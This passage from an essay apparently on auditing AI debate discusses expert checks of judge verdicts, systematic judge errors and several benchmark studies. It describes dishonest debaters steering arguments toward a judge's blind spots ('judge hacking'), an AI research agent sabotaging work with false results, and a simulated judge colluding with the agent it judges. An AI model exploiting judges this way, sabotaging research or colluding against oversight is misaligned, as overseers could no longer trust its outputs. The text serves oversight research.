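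Giving some experts more time can show how much the others are missing. Suppose the opening example really had 50 failures, 35 of them among the 985 verdicts the experts accepted. The auditor picks 200 of those verdicts at random, which should include about seven failures, and gives new experts ten times as long to check each one. If the new experts find four, the auditor can infer about 20 among all 985 and raise the total estimate from 15 to 35.

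That is closer to the truth but still too low, because the slower review missed three of the seven. Even if a still longer review found nothing new, the auditor couldn't conclude that nothing was left. RSA-2048 has factors, for example, but someone looking for them would find none in an hour, a week or a year.

### Deferring to the verdict

An expert may also accept a wrong verdict because someone else has already reached it. The trials with doctors described earlier suggest that specialists lean towards a colleague's diagnosis even when they think it hasn't influenced them.

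Experts' knowledge of the verdict is the easiest cause to test. The auditor hides the verdict from a random half of the experts. If those experts disagree with 25 of 500 verdicts and the others disagree with only 8 of 500, seeing the verdict probably suppresses disagreement. The auditor still has to find out which group is right more often.

A low flag rate in both groups doesn't prove that the experts judged independently, since they may have guessed the verdict from a one-sided transcript.

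### Why shared mistakes matter more in training

Shared mistakes would matter less if a judge's errors were random. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer in a random 10% of debates. A debater that argues for a false answer wins only one time in ten, so it does better by being honest. Now suppose another judge is always wrong about floating objects that contain air, which make up 10% of the questions, and is right about everything else. The error rate is the same, but a debater can win every time by arguing for the false answer on those questions and being honest on the rest, and training will reward it for doing so.

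Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest, and would keep training it while it was in use.

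One step in the argument is that the judge's rulings are good enough to train on. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those from human biases. They propose trial debates as evidence that systematic error is limited. In subjects like mathematics, researchers could compare people's rulings with known answers. Elsewhere, they could at least check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether known biases affect them.

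They list three objections to this evidence themselves:

- Nobody knows how little systematic error is little enough.
- Results from subjects with checkable answers may not carry over to subjects without them.
- People may have biases that nobody has identified, so nobody would think to test for them.

An expert audit helps with the second objection because experts can rule on questions that have no answer key. It can't overcome the third if the experts share the judge's unidentified biases. The plan also uses an AI model to simulate the human judge, and that model could misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging. Experts who ruled on the debates independently might detect this even if they shared the biases of the people being simulated.

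Buhl and colleagues concede that they have no good way to tell where the judge's rulings fail. They therefore assume that the agent uses every remaining error to do as much harm as possible. The agent should still be safe if serious sabotage requires more bad actions than its error rate allows. Suppose sabotage would take 40 bad actions and the agent performs 1,000 actions before the company resets it. An error rate of 1.5% allows about 15 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage, but a rate of 5% allows about 50, which is enough. The audit at the start of this section couldn't distinguish between these two failure rates.

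They also see reason for hope, because people may be less likely to make mistakes when the consequences are severe, and the errors that remain would then mostly be harmless. An auditor could ask experts how serious each confirmed failure was, but wouldn't learn how serious the failures that experts missed were.

### How debaters could seek out a judge's mistakes

A judge who is wrong about very few questions may still decide many debates wrongly, if debaters learn to steer towards those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises this problem. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may produce very different questions, and people could be wrong about most of them. A judge's record on ordinary questions could therefore be misleading, so an auditor should sample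 debates between the trained systems.

In recursive debate, debaters narrow the dispute step by step, which gives them many chances to steer it, and the judge rules only on the last claim. If a judge always believes that an iceberg displaces more water once its air escapes, a dishonest debater can try to steer every argument about melting ice to that claim. If that succeeds, the judge's mistaken ruling decides the original question, even if every other step was sound.

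Researchers call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that what matters is how a judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, not on a typical claim. An audit of randomly chosen debates measures average performance, so it could find a failure rate of 1.5% even if the dishonest debater won every debate on a rarely debated subject.

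Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a possible remedy if the members don't share the same biases. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, majority voting didn't correct the error when most jurors were copies of one model with the same false belief, and enlarging the juries from three members to seven didn't help. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters had to defend fixed statements, so the experiments didn't show what happens when debaters can look for a judge's weak points.

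Judge hacking already occurs in training with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues think it is the default outcome of debate training with current models and methods, unless developers restrict what the players can do. Human judges have different weaknesses, but *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Hiring specialists deals with limited expertise but doesn't necessarily make the rulings less biased.

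The UK AISI post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1%. The debater defending the claim could then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about any such 1%. This would protect against errors without anyone having to know which answers are wrong.

One commenter on the post objected that if the attacker chooses the 1% after seeing the topic, that 1% could cover everything relevant to the case. Questions about floating ice are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the attacker could overrule the judge on all of them, and even a true claim about ice would lose.

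Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers, a problem the auditor also faces. According to the reply, larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, and comparing these with the judge's rulings gives some idea of the rate. The other suggestion was to increase the attacker's allowance until debate stops being useful, then reduce it slightly. That would give as much protection as the method can provide, but would not show that it is enough.

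### Independence by design

Experts who answer each question before they see the debate avoid some of these shared mistakes. They can't fall for the transcript's rhetoric or defer to its apparent winner, and they don't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

Experts who answer independently also flag more correct verdicts, since they make mistakes of their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Experts who read the transcripts catch 15 of them and reject no correct verdicts. Experts who answer independently catch 35, but also reject 95 of the 950 correct verdicts. The auditor then has 130 flags to check instead of 15. If a calculation or experiment can settle each one, the lower bound on failures rises from 15 to 35.

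Control cases can show how much independence this gains. Suppose the judge gets 100 of 1,000 control debates wrong, and each of two groups of experts also gets 100 wrong:

| Experts | Wrong where the judge was wrong | Wrong where the judge was right | Covariance | Judge's failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the debate first | 60 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Answer independently | 25 of 100 | 75 of 900 | 0.015 | 75% |

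Both groups are 90% accurate, so an auditor who chose adjudicators by accuracy alone would see no difference between them. But the experts who answer independently catch almost twice as many failures.

The remaining covariance between the judge's and expert's errors comes from mistakes that need no persuasion, such as a false intuition about buoyancy that both held before the debate. An auditor who relies on control cases will underestimate these mistakes, because the controls have to be questions that somebody has already settled. An auditor who used the cause of ulcers as a control in 1980 would have recorded the wrong answer as correct.

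## What can experts still settle when the AI debaters know more than they do?

Sandwiching relies on tasks that specialists can do and current models can't. By late 2026, few such tasks remained among questions with short, definite answers.

### Scores on GPQA Diamond

Researchers usually look for this change in GPQA Diamond, a filtered set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, updated on 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

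These scores aren't directly comparable with the 65% of cases in which experts gave the question writer's answer, because the 65% covers every question collected, including any faulty ones that the filter later removed. The experts' score on Diamond itself doesn't measure how good they are at those questions either. The filter selected questions by whether experts had answered them correctly, so their score was bound to be high.

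A fair comparison would need experts who had no part in selecting the questions. The earlier rough calculation put experts at about 79% on sound questions. Such experts would probably score somewhat higher on Diamond, because the filter removed many questions that specialists get wrong. They might still score well below the models, but we can't tell from the published scores how large the gap would be.

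The models' scores are evidence of how many questions are faulty. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed among four options on the faulty ones would reach 95% only if about 6% of the questions were faulty. That is near the low end of the range that Rein, GPQA's lead author, thought possible. The inference fails if the models saw the answers in training, a real risk with a public benchmark, or if they share the question writers' misconceptions.

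### When the expert made the mistake

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 research calculations whose results had never appeared in print. Specialists in many areas of theoretical physics supplied the calculations, most of which apply a known technique to a new case. For example, one moves a published calculation about a black string (a relative of a black hole) from five dimensions to four. It took one of the original paper's authors about a day, and the researchers estimate that it would have taken other experts several. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess and compared each model's result with the specialist's.

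GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web search, Astra still got 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the literature.

Astra's score was lower at first. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a comment by the physicist Suvrat Raju, one of the study's coordinators, that puts the initial figure in the "late eighties". When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models insisted that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them, and each corrected answer matched Astra's.

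A score in the high eighties on 50 problems means about 44 right answers and roughly six apparent failures. Only one of those failures was real, so the experts must have reversed about five rulings. In that problem, the model had to work backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. No model managed this, and the researchers admit that the intended solution interprets the wording of the question somewhat loosely.

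These figures are very close to those in the earlier running example, where judges were wrong 2% of the time and experts 10%. This study had no debates or judges, but an auditor who used only the experts' first rulings would have reported a failure rate of about 12% when the true rate was 2%.

The experts settled each case by redoing their own calculations, using the models' objections to decide where to look. Tabarrok nevertheless concludes that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. Agreement between expert and model isn't conclusive here either. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so both could have made the same mistake, and the study would have scored it as a right answer. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once in each setting, so small differences between scores could be luck.

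### Whose mistake is a disagreement?

For two-answer debates, a short calculation shows when an auditor should side with the expert. Let *f* be the share of verdicts that are wrong and *e* the expert's error rate, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. When expert and verdict disagree, the chance that the verdict is the wrong one is

*f*(1 − *e*) / [*f*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *f*)]

This is above one half only if *f* is greater than *e*. The table gives the result for experts who are wrong 10% of the time.

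| Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Verdicts the experts reject | Rejections that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 340 | 79% |
| 100 | 180 | 50% |
| 20 | 116 | 16% |
| 10 | 108 | 8% |

Experts can check debaters who know more than they do, as long as the experts are wrong less often than the verdicts they check. A weak judge may pick the wrong answer 30% of the time even after hearing two brilliant debaters, and in that case about four in five of the verdicts the experts reject are actually wrong. As debate improves, a growing share of the rejections are the experts' own mistakes.

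The debaters' knowledge matters in a less direct way, because they may be able to lead judge and expert into the same error.

Experts can also spot errors in work they could not easily have produced. On the black string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Opus 5.5 failed another problem because it took the starting conditions from a related paper, although the question specified different ones. An adjudicator can catch that second error by comparing the solution with the question, without redoing the physics.

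This kind of checking still needs a specialist in the relevant field. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a specialist who spends a day on a problem costs about $800, while Astra's answer costs less than $3. An auditor can therefore check only a small sample of what the models produce.

### Where experts still have an edge

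Judging which research is worth doing is a different case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

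The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair is labelled with the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. These scores matched the labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

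The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, plus or minus about ten percentage points. Most of the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models had trouble partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. This might be easy to fix. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels.

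The gap between 77% and 60% also overstates the experts' edge, because the test includes only pairs on which somebody had a strong view. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion.

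More time might have improved the researchers' rulings, Fable 5's or both. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the schedule in the paper. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search.

A more basic limit is that the labels are based on experts' preferences, not on research results. If a model rejects the proposal that experts preferred, the test counts this as an error, even though the model could be right about which project would have succeeded.

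Models do much better in the same line of work when somebody can measure the outcome. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods produced significant reductions across ten such failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had targeted.

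Measurement may not be the whole explanation, because in both studies someone else had chosen the problem. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still better at choosing problems. In their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier question when the first proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

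### What stands behind the ruling

When the debaters know more than the expert, the value of an audit depends on what the expert can offer besides an opinion. In mathematics, programming and much of physics, the expert can offer a proof, a test or a calculation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI published them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can still run the checker. The expert then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

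An audit is most useful in these subjects because the auditor can confirm each rejection, check a random sample of the accepted verdicts in the same way, and calculate a real failure rate. The experts' unsupported opinions matter least here because firmer evidence can replace them.

In medicine, biology and history, an expert often has to rule by what the published evidence supports. Models can recall more of that evidence, so an expert who disagrees with a verdict may not have read the relevant paper. Some reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam objected to correct answers for that reason. The expert can still judge whether a cited study is sound and whether it bears on the question. An audit in these subjects measures how often verdicts depart from what the field accepts, so in 1980 it would have counted the correct verdict that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers as a debate failure.

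An expert who has only judgement to go on can still settle a question if they also set the standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI can decide what it expects of its staff even if the models know more than the staff do.

Nobody has that authority over which safety research is most promising. An audit of debates on such questions measures how often the verdicts disagree with experts, and the auditor should compare that rate with how often experts disagree with one another. Fable 5 disagreed with the labels on 40% of the *TASTE* pairs, 17 points more than the 23% on which other researchers did. On the unfiltered proposals, researchers disagreed with one another 47% of the time. A judge who tossed a coin would disagree with them 50%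 of the time, so an audit could barely tell that judge from a competent one.

Some questions of judgement depend partly on facts. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the researchers' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment would settle those. If adjudicators record which sort of disagreement they have with a verdict, the auditor can tell whether a test is worth running.

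### Reopening a ruling

The physicists' experience is a good argument for letting experts reconsider when a model disputes their ruling, but the danger is that they will defer to the model. In the running example, the verdict is right in 84% of the cases where expert and verdict disagree. An expert who knew this could reasonably withdraw every objection, and would be right more often. But this would remove the 18 objections that caught real failures along with the 98 false flags, and the audit would keep showing no failures even if the judge became much worse.

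Partial deference is harder to notice. If the experts withdrew 88 of the 98 false flags and nine of the 18 real ones, 19 flags would remain. The auditor would report a failure rate of 1.9%, almost exactly the true 2%, even though ten of the 19 flags were false and the experts had dismissed half the real failures they had found.

One safeguard is to let experts withdraw a ruling only when they can point to the error in their own work, as the physicists did. They could not withdraw it just because the model is usually right. If the expert can't find a mistake in either solution, the auditor records the case as unresolved and passes both solutions to another specialist without saying which came from the model. Yeadon and colleagues similarly hid the source of each label when they settled disputes about physics solutions.

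An auditor can also measure deference directly by challenging rulings known to be correct. A model argues for the wrong answer, and the auditor counts how many experts give way. If they abandon 10 out of 40, reopening rulings probably makes the audit lose about a quarter of the real failures that the experts had caught. Doctors reasoned worse after ChatGPT gave them planted errors, which suggests that some experts would give way. The challenges should be as persuasive as the ones experts will face in the audit, since weak arguments would make the experts look more independent than they are.

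Reopening only the disagreements introduces a bias. Each time the physicists reconsidered an answer that Astra had disputed, Astra's score could rise but not fall. In a debate audit, the winning debater has an incentive to contest a verdict that experts reject, but nobody contests one that they accept. The auditor could also let the losing debater challenge a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

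Expert rulings are easier to check when they rest on a calculation, but a challenge can still correct some slips when experts have only their judgement. In the *TASTE* discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, 9% because one didn't know of earlier work, and another 11% because the text was confusing or the question was ambiguous. A model could fairly point out any of these problems. If it instead persuades an expert to care more about novelty, the ruling changes without anyone having found an error, and the auditor should keep the original ruling in the count.
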